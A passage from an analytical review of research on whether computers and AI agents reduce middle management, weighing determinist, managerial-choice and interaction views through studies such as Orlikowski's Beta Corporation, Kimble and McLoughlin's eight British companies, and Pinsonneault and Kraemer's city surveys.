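Company leaders in both mergers made much the same argument, that technology was changing society by its own power, nobody could stop it, and the result would be progress. A Qwest board member said of fibre optics, "We can't do anything to change it." Executives at AOL and Time Warner said that televisions, computers and telephones were turning into one device anyway, so it made no sense to prevent the merger. They also said the merger was needed to bring this about, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it would happen anyway. The two companies separated in 2009.

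Leonardi and Jackson call the effect discursive closure, meaning that a way of talking suppresses a conflict instead of settling it. Critics had asked whether the AOL merger would reduce competition, and US West's employees could have asked what they stood to lose. It is reasonable to ask executives such questions about a decision they made, but not about a force of nature. The story also left out how the companies had helped create, through regulation and alliances, the conditions they described as natural. It didn't change even when the telecommunications industry collapsed.

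The study doesn't show that the executives were insincere or that the public believed them. It also doesn't refute determinism, since Leonardi and Jackson argue that the story is useful to executives whether or not it is accurate.

Pinsonneault and Kraemer cite a 1991 report that attributed 11,000 job cuts at the bank NatWest and 5,000 at British Telecom mainly to information technology. But Britain was in recession that year, and other researchers they discuss blamed such cuts on recession, foreign competition and reorganisation, which computers merely made easier.

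Suppose a company announces that AI has made 500 of its managers unnecessary. The announcement implies that the company had to dismiss them, but even if agents now do their jobs, it could have given them other work, waited for people to retire or left them more time for their staff. Someone chose to dismiss managers and chose which 500, but employees who accept that AI made the choice have no one to argue with about it.

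Such announcements are therefore weak evidence for the determinist view. They show only how companies explain their layoffs, and a company may prefer blaming AI to admitting that it hired too many people or is losing customers. Where the public dislikes AI, a company may prefer to blame something else. It is more useful to find out whether agents were doing the work before the layoffs, who does it now, and whether similar companies with the same agents kept their managers.

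### One technology, four deployments

The evidence so far concerns older technology. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026) makes a case for managerial choice that is specific to AI. Its model builds on Garicano's knowledge hierarchy, with one layer of workers and one of experts. The experts stand in for middle managers insofar as middle managers handle exceptions and check quality.

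In the model, AI makes confident mistakes, so a person must check its output, and only someone who knows enough to do the task can. The company can put AI in the worker layer or the expert layer, and use it to replace people's effort (automation) or extend what they can do (augmentation).

| Deployment | What the AI does | Who checks it | Skill required of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker automation | Carries out the easier tasks | Workers | Rises |
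| Worker augmentation | Helps workers with tasks beyond their knowledge | Experts | Falls |
| Expert automation | Answers workers' questions | Experts | Falls |
| Expert augmentation | Helps experts answer faster | Experts | Falls |

The skill requirement rises in the first case partly because workers can't check tasks they don't understand. It also rises because the company now needs fewer workers, so paying them all for extra knowledge costs less, and workers who know more interrupt the experts less often. More reliable AI therefore raises the requirement further. In the other three cases, help with hard problems becomes cheaper, so the company saves money by hiring people who know less.

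Xu and colleagues use this to interpret research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on a recent fall in junior employment. In that research, early-career employment fell by about 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, mainly where AI automates tasks, while senior employment held steady or grew. Xu and colleagues conclude that the fall reflects companies' decisions to automate and is "not an inevitable consequence" of generative AI. The evidence is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't establish it, because some occupations may be easier to automate, which would leave companies with less choice than in the model.

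The results for the span of control point the other way. Xu and colleagues find that in all four deployments the span, here the number of workers per expert, first shrinks and then grows as AI improves. Expert augmentation is the easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose a worker handles one problem an hour. With the wages Xu and colleagues use in their charts, their formulas give these results:

| Expert's time per question | Problems workers solve alone | Workers per expert |
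|---|---|---|
| 48 minutes (no AI) | 65% | 3.6 |
| 36 minutes | 49% | 3.3 |
| 24 minutes | 33% | 3.7 |
| 12 minutes | 16% | 6.0 |

When AI first shortens the answers, the company hires less knowledgeable workers, who ask so many more questions that it needs more experts. Later the answers become so short that the number of questions hardly matters. Worker augmentation follows the same pattern. In expert automation, the span drops as soon as the company adopts the system, because workers' skills fall and experts must check all the AI's answers. It recovers as the AI learns to answer more. In worker automation, the span shrinks at first because the company employs fewer workers but still needs about as many experts. It grows once the remaining workers know enough to need little help.

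According to the formulas, the early shrinkage occurs in worker automation only if workers could solve fewer than half of the problems before AI, and in the two kinds of augmentation only if they could solve more than half. No single company would therefore see it in all four cases. The eventual growth is more general, and if worker automation is very capable and reliable, the experts disappear.

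The model supports the choice view on skills, where the same technology can push in either direction, and the determinist view on hierarchy, where every route leads to wider spans. It also gives the choice view some support on timing. Executives who cut middle managers early are acting on a forecast of later improvements, since the technology doesn't yet require the cuts, and they may lose those managers just when the company has the most AI output to check.

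The model leaves out office politics, however. Its companies maximise profit, and no manager in them wants a bigger department. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that regulation, liability, old computer systems and existing expertise limit which deployment a company can choose. They also assume that companies have a person check all AI output. A company could choose to check less, and it would immediately need fewer experts but miss more mistakes.

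### Whether competition leaves a choice

Xu and colleagues model one company and leave competition for later work, and determinists will object most strongly to that omission. If worker automation turns out to be the cheapest deployment, companies that prefer another will lose business or copy their rivals. Only one of the four options will then remain, even though executives were free to choose any of them.

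Astley and Van de Ven (1983), in *Central Perspectives and Debates in Organization Theory*, treat strategic choice and natural selection as separate schools of thought. The first deals with single organisations and the second with populations of them, the same difference of scale that Dafoe pointed to. Astley and Van de Ven reconcile the two only partially, and the remaining disagreement is about how much selection leaves for managers to decide.

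Competition probably leaves a lot undecided when the options cost nearly the same. A hypothetical insurer with revenue of $500 million a year, for example, could use agents to replace junior staff or to assist them. If assisting them cost $1 million more, the difference would be 0.2% of revenue. Winning or losing one large contract would hide that difference, so rivals would have trouble noticing the cheaper method, let alone copying it. The choice matters to staff, though, because it determines whether the insurer hires a few experienced people or many beginners.

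Supporters of the choice view should concede that the reply is much weaker when the savings are large, for example when a company with thin margins could halve its number of managers.

Imitation is more ambiguous than competition. Companies often copy an admired rival before anyone knows whether its new structure works, and AI agents are so new that few can know. If many companies remove a management layer because a famous one did, their structures will look alike, as a determinist predicts, even though the technology didn't force them to change. Uniform outcomes therefore support determinism only if the companies that refused to follow did worse.

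Supporters of social shaping reply that earlier choices helped set the costs. The Air Force's money made numerical control better and cheaper, so a manager who bought it in the 1960s could truthfully call it the economical option. Similarly, if AI developers put most of their effort into agents that work alone and little into tools that assist people, automation will become cheaper than assistance, and companies will have a sound business reason to choose it. Even competition can result from a decision, as it did for Energy Inc., which held more than 95% of its market until deregulation.

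But the people deciding in these examples are generals, software developers and legislators. The reply supports the claim that people decide, and somewhat weakens the claim that managers do. When a middle manager's job disappears because a developer in another country made automation cheap, that manager experiences the change much as technological determinism describes it.

Managers keep the most influence over decisions that affect a company's competitive position slowly or not at all, such as which positions to cut first, what happens to the people in them, and how carefully to check the agents' work. Pinsonneault and Kraemer tried to derive testable predictions about the number of middle managers by sorting companies according to who controls computing and who makes the other decisions.

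## The case that technology and managers shape each other

Sorting companies by who controls computing works only if the same people stay in control after a new system arrives. Supporters of the interaction view doubt that they do. A department can lose its independence when the system starts running and recover much of it over the next year, once its managers have learned to use the system for their own purposes. Executives may respond by altering the system. Anyone who studies the company at a single moment sees only one stage of this process and may mistake it for the final result.

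### Three kinds of cause

Markus and Robey (1988), in *Information Technology and Organizational Change*, classified theories about computers in organisations by how they explain the cause of change. In the first group, external forces cause change. In the second, people cause it by acting to reach their goals. In the third, it emerges unpredictably from the interaction of people and events. The first two groups are general forms of the determinist and choice views, and the interaction view belongs to the third.

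An unpredictable result can still make sense afterwards. A head office might install software to track sales visits, hoping to do without its regional managers. If salespeople then log visits they never made, head office may stop trusting the figures and ask the regional managers to check them, a new task that nobody intended to create. Someone who knew all about the software and head office's plans would still have predicted the wrong outcome.

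Markus and Robey also distinguished static theories from dynamic ones. A static theory links causes to outcomes, as in "large firms with central computers have fewer middle managers". A dynamic theory explains the sequence of events that leads to an outcome. In *Information Technology, Materiality, and Organizational Change* (2013), Robey, Anderson and Raymond look back on Robey's forty years of research and explain why he moved from static to dynamic theories. In a study he co-wrote in 1986, the most common effects of new systems were "accidental" and widely scattered. He came to think that adding more causes to a static theory wouldn't resolve such contradictions.

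Orlikowski and Robey (1991), in *Information Technology and the Structuring of Organizations*, point out that the 1988 article recommended emergent theories without supplying one. They borrowed one, structuration, from the British social theorist Anthony Giddens. It holds that people's actions create the rules of an organisation, and the rules then shape what people do next. Giddens compared this to language. Speakers rely on the rules of English to make themselves understood, but the rules survive only because people keep speaking that way.

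### A system that its users changed

In *The Duality of Technology*, Orlikowski (1991) applied the idea to machines and software. Her model has four influences. People make a technology and keep modifying it. The technology makes some of their actions easier and others harder. The organisation's rules, budgets and habits affect how people design and use the technology. Their use of it usually reinforces those rules and habits, and occasionally changes them.

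She tried the model on a software consultancy she calls Beta Corporation, which had over 13,000 consultants in 1987. Over eight months she followed five projects and conducted 120 formal interviews. Beta's senior managers wanted to finish projects faster and have each senior manager supervise more consultants. They had a small technical group build software tools that turned the firm's written procedures, which consultants had often ignored, into steps that were hard to avoid.

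The tools sped up consultants' work but limited their choices. One tool laid out computer screens automatically, but only in formats it already contained. Consultants could still design a screen by hand, but that would have upset a tight schedule. When clients wanted a different format, consultants told them that the tools wouldn't work any other way. The technology seemed to determine the outcome partly because consultants found it convenient to say that it did.

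On one project the consultants found the tools so restrictive that they secretly bypassed them for about a month. When the firm found out, it stopped this and told the consultants they "weren't team players". But the consultants also convinced their project managers that the tools were too rigid, and technical staff altered the software to give the consultants a little more discretion. Their evasion had changed a system that managers built to control the work.

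Orlikowski didn't expect users to continue to prevail over the tools, because new recruits were learning to build systems only with those tools and fewer of them would realise that there was any other way. The interaction view therefore allows that a technology can become harder to change as people get used to it.

Orlikowski uses the term interpretive flexibility for the degree to which users take part in making a technology what it is, either by altering it or by deciding what it is for. The equipment, the users' knowledge and the organisation's rules all limit this flexibility. It tends to be lower when one company designs a technology and another uses it. That separation also helps explain why determinists and supporters of the choice view disagree. Researchers who study designers see people arguing about what to build, while those who study customers see a finished product change how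 people work.

AI agents fit the model imperfectly. Most companies buy them from a developer they have no influence over, which should make the agents rigid, but a middle manager who writes an agent's instructions in plain English is designing part of the system as well as using it. Orlikowski also held that technology has no effect until people use it. This is still true of an agent in that someone has to start it and decide its scope, but an agent that takes fifty steps alone does much more between human decisions than Beta's tools did.

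### Two questions that people merge

People who debate technology and work often treat two questions as one. The first is whether change has material causes, such as what a machine can do, or social causes, such as what people believe and want. The second is whether the outcome is fixed or open. All four combinations of answers have supporters, but Leonardi and Barley (2008) argue in *Materiality and change* that researchers wrongly assume that material causes produce fixed outcomes and social causes leave them open.

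| | Outcome fixed | Outcome open |
|---|---|---|
| **Material causes** | Early contingency theory: each type of production technology requires a particular form of organisation | Ergonomics: equipment directly shapes behaviour, but people can redesign it or refuse to use it |
| **Social causes** | Deskilling theory: managers' belief in separating planning from doing makes the loss of skill inevitable | Social constructivism: people work out among themselves what a technology will do to their work |

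The bottom left cell is awkward for supporters of the choice view. A later review, *What's Under Construction Here?* (Leonardi and Barley, 2010), places David Noble there, although his history of machine tools is a standard example of social choice. If managers always want more control over their workers and always choose machines that provide it, people are the cause, but the result is as fixed as any in Leavitt and Whisler. Someone who predicts that executives will inevitably use AI agents to get rid of the managers below them is likewise describing a social cause that leaves no room for choice.

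The top right cell is easy to overlook. An agent without access to the payroll system can't change anyone's pay, whatever its users believe about it. That limit is material, but an administrator may be able to remove it in a minute.

Supporters of the interaction view therefore have to show that material and social causes both matter, and also that the outcome stays open. Evidence for the first claim doesn't by itself support the second, because users everywhere might respond to a system in the same way. For this reason, *Materiality and change* urges researchers to stop collecting cases in which one technology had different results in different places, and to ask instead why different organisations so often end up with similar results.

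### Sixty-five managers in eight companies

In a study published in 1995, Kimble and McLoughlin looked at how both technology and managerial choice affected managers. They interviewed 65 managers from different levels and departments at eight British companies, four in services and four in manufacturing, that had introduced integrated computer systems. Each interview lasted between an hour and a half and two hours. They also spoke to personnel and computing managers, watched people at work for short periods, and read minutes, strategy plans and organisation charts. The longest case covered two years.

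Company A made pharmaceutical and agricultural chemicals. Its production staff were the company's heroes because they always delivered by the end of the month, and the warehouse had to give them whatever they asked for. The warehouse manager described the warehouse as a "dumping ground" for less able, less healthy and older employees. The company knew it was carrying too much stock and assumed the warehouse was to blame.

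It then installed a manufacturing resources planning system, which is software for planning a factory's staff, materials and machines together. The warehouse could now release material only if the request exactly matched the master production schedule, and production had to record materials as it used them. Senior managers and directors could soon see how carelessly production had been treating its stock. Production had ordered full drums when half-full ones were already on site, and had sometimes used untested material and then had to scrap the whole batch.

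Much the same happened at Company G, a family-owned chain of out-of-town stores, where the buyers were the heroes. The company linked its tills to a stock system, and senior managers gradually discovered that some of the buyers' famous bargains were filling the warehouses with goods that didn't sell until the stores discounted them. The store managers, whom the company had seen as people who opened and shut the stores, began to clash openly with the purchasing department.

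Technological determinism can explain a good part of both cases. The planning system couldn't work without accurate records, and accurate records embarrassed anyone who had been careless. But Company A's purchasing director said the company wanted the system partly to force responsibility down the management line, and Company G trained its store managers in finance so they could run their own budgets. Without those decisions, the same data might have changed very little.

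No one had planned the shift in power either. Kimble and McLoughlin found little sign that executives had chosen what to record in order to weaken a department, and most managers understood the politics of the data only after the system was running. The American parent company even undermined a system whose form it had dictated. When its president telephoned to ask about a particular order, Company A would change the schedule that everyone was supposed to follow.

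### Executives who refused to type

Senior managers at several companies saw that the new systems could let them remove layers of middle management. To do that, they would have had to use the systems to get information themselves, and many were unwilling to. They associated keyboards with typists and had subordinates prepare summaries on paper. A senior personnel manager at Company E saw no point in paying managers high salaries "to sit at a keyboard". At Company D, a manager had to close his door when he drafted letters on a word processor, because his boss had told him he wasn't being paid to be a "glorified typist".

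So the executives still needed the managers they had hoped to remove. The simple form of the choice view has difficulty explaining this, since the people in charge wanted fewer managers and had the means to cut them, but hindered the cuts themselves. The executives said that they lacked the skills and that the systems didn't hold the information they wanted in a suitable form. Kimble and McLoughlin thought the real obstacle was status, because some senior managers seemed to take pride in having people to process information for them.

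A determinist can reply that the obstacle was temporary. Some of the managers in the study did change their minds about keyboards, and few executives today would be ashamed to type. The case is therefore better evidence that such obstacles delay an outcome than that they change it. It also suggests a simple way to check claims about AI, which is to see whether executives personally put questions to the agents or ask a subordinate to do it.

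The companies did cut some managers, but prejudice strongly influenced whom they cut. Those who lost their jobs in restructurings were almost always older managers, who were widely assumed to be unable to cope with new technology. But a district billing manager at Company C, a telecommunications company, had seen all 250 people in the division eventually learn the system, although older staff had many reservations.

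### One system, two managers

The clearest evidence against both simpler views comes from two repair managers in the same department of Company C. Kimble and McLoughlin asked each whether the system gave him more control over his subordinates. The first said it definitely did. He was at work by 7.05, and by 7.10 he knew how the previous day had gone, while his subordinates were still in bed. He made a junior manager report every week on how many jobs were done and what had gone wrong, and he questioned people about the figures as soon as he saw them.

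The second manager could see the same information. He thought watching the work electronically put less pressure on people than having the boss beside them, but he still went and sat with them because he felt a manager had to "be seen to be out there with them".

The two managers had the same system and the same employer, so neither the system nor the company's culture can explain the difference between them. Kimble and McLoughlin attribute the difference to each manager's choice. Either interview alone would have supported a simpler explanation. The first seems to show a system turning supervision into remote monitoring, and the second seems to show a company's culture resisting that change.

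Such differences may not last, however. Suppose a department has 20 repair managers, half of whom monitor by terminal and supervise 12 people each, while the other half visit their staff and supervise 8 each. Together they supervise 200 people. If the company required everyone to monitor by terminal, it would need only 17 managers. How long the visiting style survives depends on whether executives notice the cost of the extra managers and whether the visits achieve something that the terminal doesn't. The study has no figures on either man's results, so we can't tell from it which style a competitive market would have favoured.

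### How production regained its discretion

The planning system at Company A did not end production's independence, though at first it seemed to. Up to 70% of the processes were missing their target dates. Each month began with a new plan, and by the end of the second week production had gone through it and, with the planning department's consent, changed the parts it said were not feasible. Some of the work always slipped into the following month, which the company called the "bow wave effect".

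Senior managers concluded that the plant had less capacity than they had thought and decided to allow for about three lost days in every thirty, which cut the target by a tenth. Production managers accepted the easier schedule and still fell slightly short of it. The head of the project realised that they were treating the new figure as their target, so the company had only lowered the target. The warehouse manager noticed that production also made itself look ahead by delaying the schedule by a day and catching up during the night.

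This only partly restored the old arrangement, because production still had to work with a schedule and other departments could still see its records. But its managers had learned which parts of the schedule were negotiable, and had recovered some discretion without any change in their formal authority. At Company C, too, junior managers found ways to hide what was happening in their areas, and the company responded by changing how it supervised them.

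The timetable also slipped. Company A's project head had expected to have everything sorted out within about a year, but fourteen months after the changeover thought it would take two or three. A researcher who visited only in the first months would have reported that the computer had broken production's power. But a year later, production managers were bargaining over the computer's schedule much as they had once bargained with the warehouse, and with more success than senior managers had expected.

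### Why Kimble and McLoughlin reject the simpler models

They call the two simpler views the Technology Impact Model and the Social Impact Model. Their main objection is that both treat change as the effect of one thing on another, with a stable result. In their cases, results differed between people who used the same system, and those results kept changing after the system was in place. The first model also leaves out the decisions that gave the technology its effect, such as letting the warehouse refuse a request. The second overstates managers' foresight and leaves out how the systems gradually changed people's attitudes, including those to keyboards.

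Kimble and McLoughlin go too far when they say that both models predict a uniformity that doesn't exist. Earlier in the same article, they acknowledge that each model can, in theory, predict a wide range of outcomes. Their Technology Impact Model, in which the manager's role shrinks until it disappears, is also a stronger form of determinism than Dafoe's, which concerns how costs and competition affect whole industries over decades. Two repair managers with different habits don't contradict Dafoe's theory. Kimble and McLoughlin refute the idea that installing a system determines how managers will work, but their evidence covers eight companies observed for two years at most, so it can't show where competition would eventually have taken those companies.

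### Whether the view predicts anything

Kimble and McLoughlin admit that their data can be read through any of the three models, and that their own model can't predict an outcome as a deterministic one would. Critics could therefore object that it fits any outcome. Robey and colleagues concede much of this, accepting that theories of social processes are indeterminate and adding that the same explanations would fit a new marketing programme as well as a new computer system.

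The best reply is that the interaction view predicts how the change will happen, though not how many managers will remain. People in one firm should use the same system differently, and how they use it should change after installation, even if the software and the market stay the same. They should also find workarounds where the system gets in their way, and some of these will lead the organisation to change the system or its rules. Each of these predictions could turn out to be false. If a company's managers all used a system as its designers intended, and still did two years later, the view would have failed there.

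Variation within a firm is the easiest of these to find and the least informative about hierarchies. Leonardi and Barley expect differences in how a technology is used to shrink as one moves from individuals to groups to whole organisations. Their example is WebEx, software for meetings and shared documents. Individuals use different features. Academics as a group may use it to write together, while managers use it for presentations. Companies in general use it to spread their workforce over many places. If AI agents follow this pattern, managers could use them in many different ways while their companies all ended up with about the same number of management layers.

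Drift is more informative, as long as the researcher predicts its direction in advance. Determinists also expect use to change after installation, but learning should move people toward the most efficient use of the system. At Company A, production managers learned how to get an easier target, which a determinist wouldn't expect. AI agents will make drift harder to study because developers keep updating them, so if managers use an agent differently after a year, the reason may be that the agent itself has changed.

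Workarounds test the interaction view against the choice view, because those in charge can try to stop them. The evidence is mixed. Beta stopped the workaround but changed the tools. In another case that Robey and colleagues describe, staff worked around a new company-wide system they didn't fully understand, until management used its formal authority to make them use it as intended. This second case favours the choice view, because management got what it wanted. A supporter of the interaction view would need to predict when users can resist. Orlikowski's account suggests that they can while they still know how to do the work without the system.

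Research on how organisations adjust to new technology, reviewed by Leonardi and Barley, offers a sharper prediction, that a technology changes an organisation's structure only to the extent that it changes who deals with whom, and on what terms. The main example is Stephen Barley's study of hospital scanners. Technicians who ran the new computerised scanners had to interpret images as they appeared, so radiologists began to treat them more like colleagues than they did the technicians who took ordinary X-rays. The departments slowly split into two social systems, which nobody had planned, although radiologists kept their professional dominance.

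On this view, an agent that drafts a middle manager's weekly report should have little effect on the hierarchy if the same people still send, receive and discuss the report. An agent that answers a vice-president's questions about a project should have a larger effect, even if it does less work, because it removes a reason for the vice-president to speak to the manager in between. A determinist who counts the hours each agent saves would predict the opposite, so researchers could test the two predictions against each other.

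Retrospective interviews are a weak way to test these claims. Kimble and McLoughlin interviewed managers after their companies had installed the systems, so most accounts of earlier practices relied on memory. Managers who had benefited from the change had reason to exaggerate earlier problems, while those who had lost influence had reason to blame the computer. Interviews with current staff also tend to miss people who lost their jobs. The two-year case at Company A is stronger evidence because Kimble and McLoughlin followed part of it as it happened, and because managers on different sides of the dispute described the same slippage.

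Research of this kind also tends to start after the technology has been bought, as studies of a technology's "impact" usually do. Leonardi and Barley warn that users may then be free only within limits the researcher never sees. Company A spent three years discussing its system and considered three alternatives before it chose one. The study describes how production managers got round the schedule in much more detail than it describes whose views were overruled when the company decided which system to buy.

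A better test would record how people worked before the system arrived, then follow the same people for several years. Companies that use AI agents could do this more easily than companies could in 1995, because software can log every change to an agent's permissions and every time someone rejects its work. The logs would show drift and some workarounds, but not the conversations in which managers agreed to them. The test would also need to count middle managers, which Kimble and McLoughlin did not do, to learn whether a company ends up with more or fewer of them.

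## What earlier computer systems did to middle management

Other researchers have counted managers, and their counts disagree. Pinsonneault and Kraemer's 1993 review covers sixteen studies published between 1960 and 1988. Seven pointed to fewer middle managers and nine to more. Only eight measured the number of managers or management levels directly, four on each side. The rest looked at something related, such as who made which decisions, and Pinsonneault and Kraemer inferred the effect on the number of managers.

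### Seven studies against nine

Thomas Whisler, co-author of the 1958 forecast, concluded in 1970 from interviews in 19 insurance companies that computers had reduced the number of management levels and moved decisions upward. In 1986 Crowston, Malone and Lin studied the merger of two divisions that handled pay and benefits, where staff had begun to use computer conferencing. The number of line middle managers fell and the number of specialists higher up rose, while total staff stayed the same. But a merger usually leaves some managers with duplicate jobs, so it is hard to say how much of the change the software caused.

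By contrast, a 1964 study by Lee compared the staff of a shoe manufacturer before and after it computerised its merchandising and production planning. Clerical staff fell by 17% and managerial staff rose by more than 22%. The study included the data-processing department, so some of the extra managers may have been running the computers. Meyer's 1968 study of 254 city, county and state governments found that automation was associated with more management levels, especially in the middle, and with wider spans of control for first-line supervisors. Wider spans at the bottom should reduce the number of managers needed above, so the governments must have had other reasons for adding levels.

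Pinsonneault and Kraemer thought the evidence for an increase was stronger. More studies supported it, they covered more industries and departments, and most used more systematic methods. Pinsonneault and Kraemer still declined to draw a firm conclusion, partly because studies on both sides used such loose definitions.

The disagreement may also reflect when the studies appeared. The four direct studies that found an increase appeared between 1964 and 1977. The four that found a decrease appeared in 1960, 1970, 1986 and 1988, and they include both direct studies from the 1980s. A determinist could argue that computers had become good enough to replace managers by the 1980s, but two studies are too few to establish that. American companies also faced more foreign competition in that decade, which could also explain the decrease.

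Some of the studies also explain how computers that take over managers' work could leave those managers with more to do. Klatzky found what she called a cascade in 53 state employment agencies. When computers took over routine tasks from lower-level managers, their superiors noticed the spare time and handed down some of their own work, which freed them to take on work from the level above. George studied 224 city governments and thought that lower-level managers had taken decisions from their superiors on their own initiative, to gain authority. Both studies describe how managers' jobs grew, but neither counted the managers.

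### Who controls computing and who decides the rest

Pinsonneault and Kraemer suspected that the conflicting results came from different kinds of organisation. They sorted organisations by whether top or middle managers choose, configure and extend the computer systems, and by which of them make the other important decisions. When top managers make those other decisions, middle managers mostly pass on information and apply rules, which computers can do, but when middle managers make them, much of their work requires judgment.

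| | Other decisions centralised | Other decisions decentralised |
|---|---|---|
| **Top managers control computing** | Large fall in middle managers | Small fall, perhaps only relative to other staff |
| **Middle managers control computing** | Small rise | Large rise |

The determinist view predicts a fall in the left column, where the work is routine, and a rise in the right column. The choice view predicts a fall in the top row and a rise in the bottom row. The two views therefore agree on the top-left and bottom-right cells, where the changes are large, and disagree on the other two, where the changes are small.

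Suppose the partners of an architecture firm choose all its software, but its project managers make the design decisions. A determinist would expect the firm to end up with more project managers, since the software frees them for work it can't do. Pinsonneault and Kraemer's framework predicts slightly fewer, or the same number in a growing firm, because the partners will cut whatever they can. The framework leans towards the choice view because, based on earlier research by Kraemer and Dutton, it gives more weight to who controls computing than to who makes the other decisions.

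They devised the framework after reading the sixteen studies, which means that those studies can illustrate it but can't test it.

### Energy Inc.

For a first test, the researchers wanted a centralised organisation with many computers, where the effect should be easiest to see. They chose Energy Inc., the gas distributor, where a vice-president had to approve every major decision. By 1990 its staff were using about 50 major applications, 26 of them in finance and administration, through some 500 microcomputers.

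If the number of middle managers had grown in line with total staff after 1988, the company would have had 183 in 1991 instead of 155. Most of the software behind the cuts predated deregulation, but executives kept buying more. Between 1987 and 1990, the number of microcomputers rose by 75% and the number of applications by 32%.

The Energy Inc. case supports the framework's prediction but does little to separate the determinist and choice views, because the company belongs in the top left cell, where both predict a fall. A company in a cell where they disagree would have been a harder test.

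### A survey of 155 cities

*Middle Management Downsizing* (Pinsonneault and Kraemer, 1997) reports a survey of 155 city governments. Cities that made more use of computing tended to have fewer middle managers if decisions were centralised, and more if decisions were decentralised. Pinsonneault and Kraemer concluded that the effect depended fundamentally on who controlled computing, whose interests it served and what middle managers did.

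This is the best evidence for the framework, because city governments do broadly similar work, yet the association was positive among some and negative among others. It also counts against the view that computers have one typical effect on management.

However, a large middle management could be the cause of decentralised computing rather than its result. A city with many powerful middle managers might let them run their own computers because it can't easily refuse. To rule that out, researchers would need to follow cities as control of computing changed hands.

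### Two cities over ten years

Pinsonneault and Kraemer (2002), in *Exploring the Role of Information Technology in Organizational Downsizing*, followed two Californian cities, which they called New City and Old City. They conducted 73 interviews in 1985, 1990 and 1995 and read the cities' budgets and computing plans for every year in between. Both cities kept control of computing centralised throughout. The middle managers were the heads of divisions and sections, as at Energy Inc.

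New City invested heavily in linked systems and by 1995 had a personal computer for every employee. Old City had one for every three employees, and many of its systems didn't exchange data. Old City's managers waited up to 15 days after a budget period closed for figures that were already 30 days old. The study tracked 187 applications that could plausibly affect staffing.

| | New City 1985 | New City 1990 | New City 1995 | Old City 1985 | Old City 1990 | Old City 1995 |
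|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications in use | 105 | 128 | 138 | 91 | 96 | 102 |
| Middle managers | 88 | 113 | 69 | 88 | 94 | 71 |
| Operations employees | 506 | 674 | 490 | 593 | 703 | 636 |

Until 1990, revenues and middle management grew in both cities, even though New City was buying software quickly. Then a recession and cuts in state funding reduced revenue per resident by more than 30% in New City and 70% in Old City. New City cut its middle managers by 39% and Old City by 24%.

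Computers clearly helped New City downsize. A new budgeting system let the city manager monitor each department's spending directly, whereas staff had previously compiled the figures by hand. The city manager called the system "a key to my downsizing strategy" and said it had let the city eliminate two positions. A mapping system scheduled street repairs and sent out work orders, replacing coordination by middle managers in three departments. The city merged one of those departments into the other two, and the number of middle managers across them fell from 58 to 31.

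Pinsonneault and Kraemer credit the mapping system with making the merger possible, but their dates leave this uncertain. They place the merger at the beginning of 1990 in one passage and in 1991 in another, and the system was not fully running until the end of 1990.

In Old City, a senior assistant to the city manager said, "IT had nothing to do with the city's downsizing." The city had bought hand-held computers for reading water meters, which reduced errors, but it employed four meter readers both before and after. It also had to hire a specialist to fix its new network.

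Pinsonneault and Kraemer concluded that falling revenue caused the cuts in both cities, and that computing made New City's cuts easier and more selective. They suggested that new systems create slack, or spare capacity, which an organisation absorbs in good years and managers remove in bad ones. This would explain why New City bought most of its systems years before it cut anyone, though they acknowledged having no direct evidence for it.

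The staff counts are weaker evidence that computing reduced middle management than this account suggests. Both cities began the decade with 88 middle managers. The city with far better systems ended it with 69, and the other with 71. New City cut more after 1990, but it had also added more before then.

New City looks better after adjusting for population, which grew by 55% there and by 27% in Old City. Middle managers per resident fell by about half in New City and by a little over a third in Old City. Total staff per thousand residents fell from about seven in both cities to 4.5 in New City and 5.9 in Old City. If services stayed equally good, which the study did not measure directly, computing may have helped New City serve many more people without adding managers. But New City had also begun to restrain labour costs in the 1980s, when Old City was trying to revive its economy instead.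 Pinsonneault and Kraemer say they can't separate the effect of that early decision from the effect of the computers.

Cities are also an unusual test of the determinist view, because no rival takes over a city that employs too many managers. Three of the nine studies on the "more managers" side of the 1993 review also covered governments. A determinist could therefore argue that computers increase middle management only where there is no competition, but that doesn't explain the direct counts, because three of the four that found an increase came from manufacturing.

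### Systems that inform and systems that connect

Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, argue that computing, which most of this research treats as a single quantity, combines two technologies with opposite effects. Because communication became easier, ambassadors who once settled matters of war and peace alone now take instructions from home. Easier access to information, by contrast, lets nurses diagnose complaints that used to need a doctor.

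Bloom and colleagues tested the idea on up to 950 manufacturing plants in America and Europe, averaging about 250 employees each. Interviewers telephoned plant managers and asked how much they could invest without head office's approval, and who decided on hiring, new products and sales. The researchers then matched the answers to records of each company's software. Their example of an information technology was enterprise resource planning (ERP), which combines a company's records of orders, stock, staff and money in one system. Their example of a communication technology was intranets, the private networks that link a company's sites.

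In the 2013 discussion-paper version, Bloom and colleagues found that plant managers scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher on autonomy in companies with ERP, and lower by about the same amount in companies with intranets. Software that helps production workers design and make parts was associated with more autonomy for workers and wider spans of control for plant managers. But a 60% increase in the use of such software, comparable to the gap between European and American computing investment, was associated with a span only 0.4% wider.

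Differences in how well companies are run cannot explain both results. If well-run companies bought more of every kind of software and also trusted their managers more, intranets would go with more autonomy, as ERP does, but they go with less. Bloom and colleagues also estimated ERP's effect using companies' distance from Walldorf, Germany, where the leading ERP supplier, SAP, is based. Companies in continental Europe were less likely to have ERP the farther they were from Walldorf, and distance should have little effect on a plant manager's authority except through ERP. They again found that ERP increased autonomy.

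These results support determinists in a way the city studies did not, because the technology's properties predict the direction of change across many companies and countries. But Bloom and colleagues measured authority and spans of control rather than the number of middle managers. On why large American companies removed management layers, they cite research by Guadalupe and Wulf that emphasises competition rather than computing.

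### Collaborative tools and the share of managers

*Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations*, a more recent study published in *Management Science*, does measure the number of managers. It covers 3,017 public companies from 2010 to 2019. The tools it examines, such as Jira and Smartsheet, let team members share documents, assign tasks and see one another's progress.

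The study starts from the idea that software can reduce the need for managers in two ways. Monitoring software lets each manager supervise more people. Collaborative tools let staff solve more problems among themselves, so they need less supervision. In either case, a company can operate with a smaller share of managers, but decisions should reliably move down to staff only when staff need less supervision.

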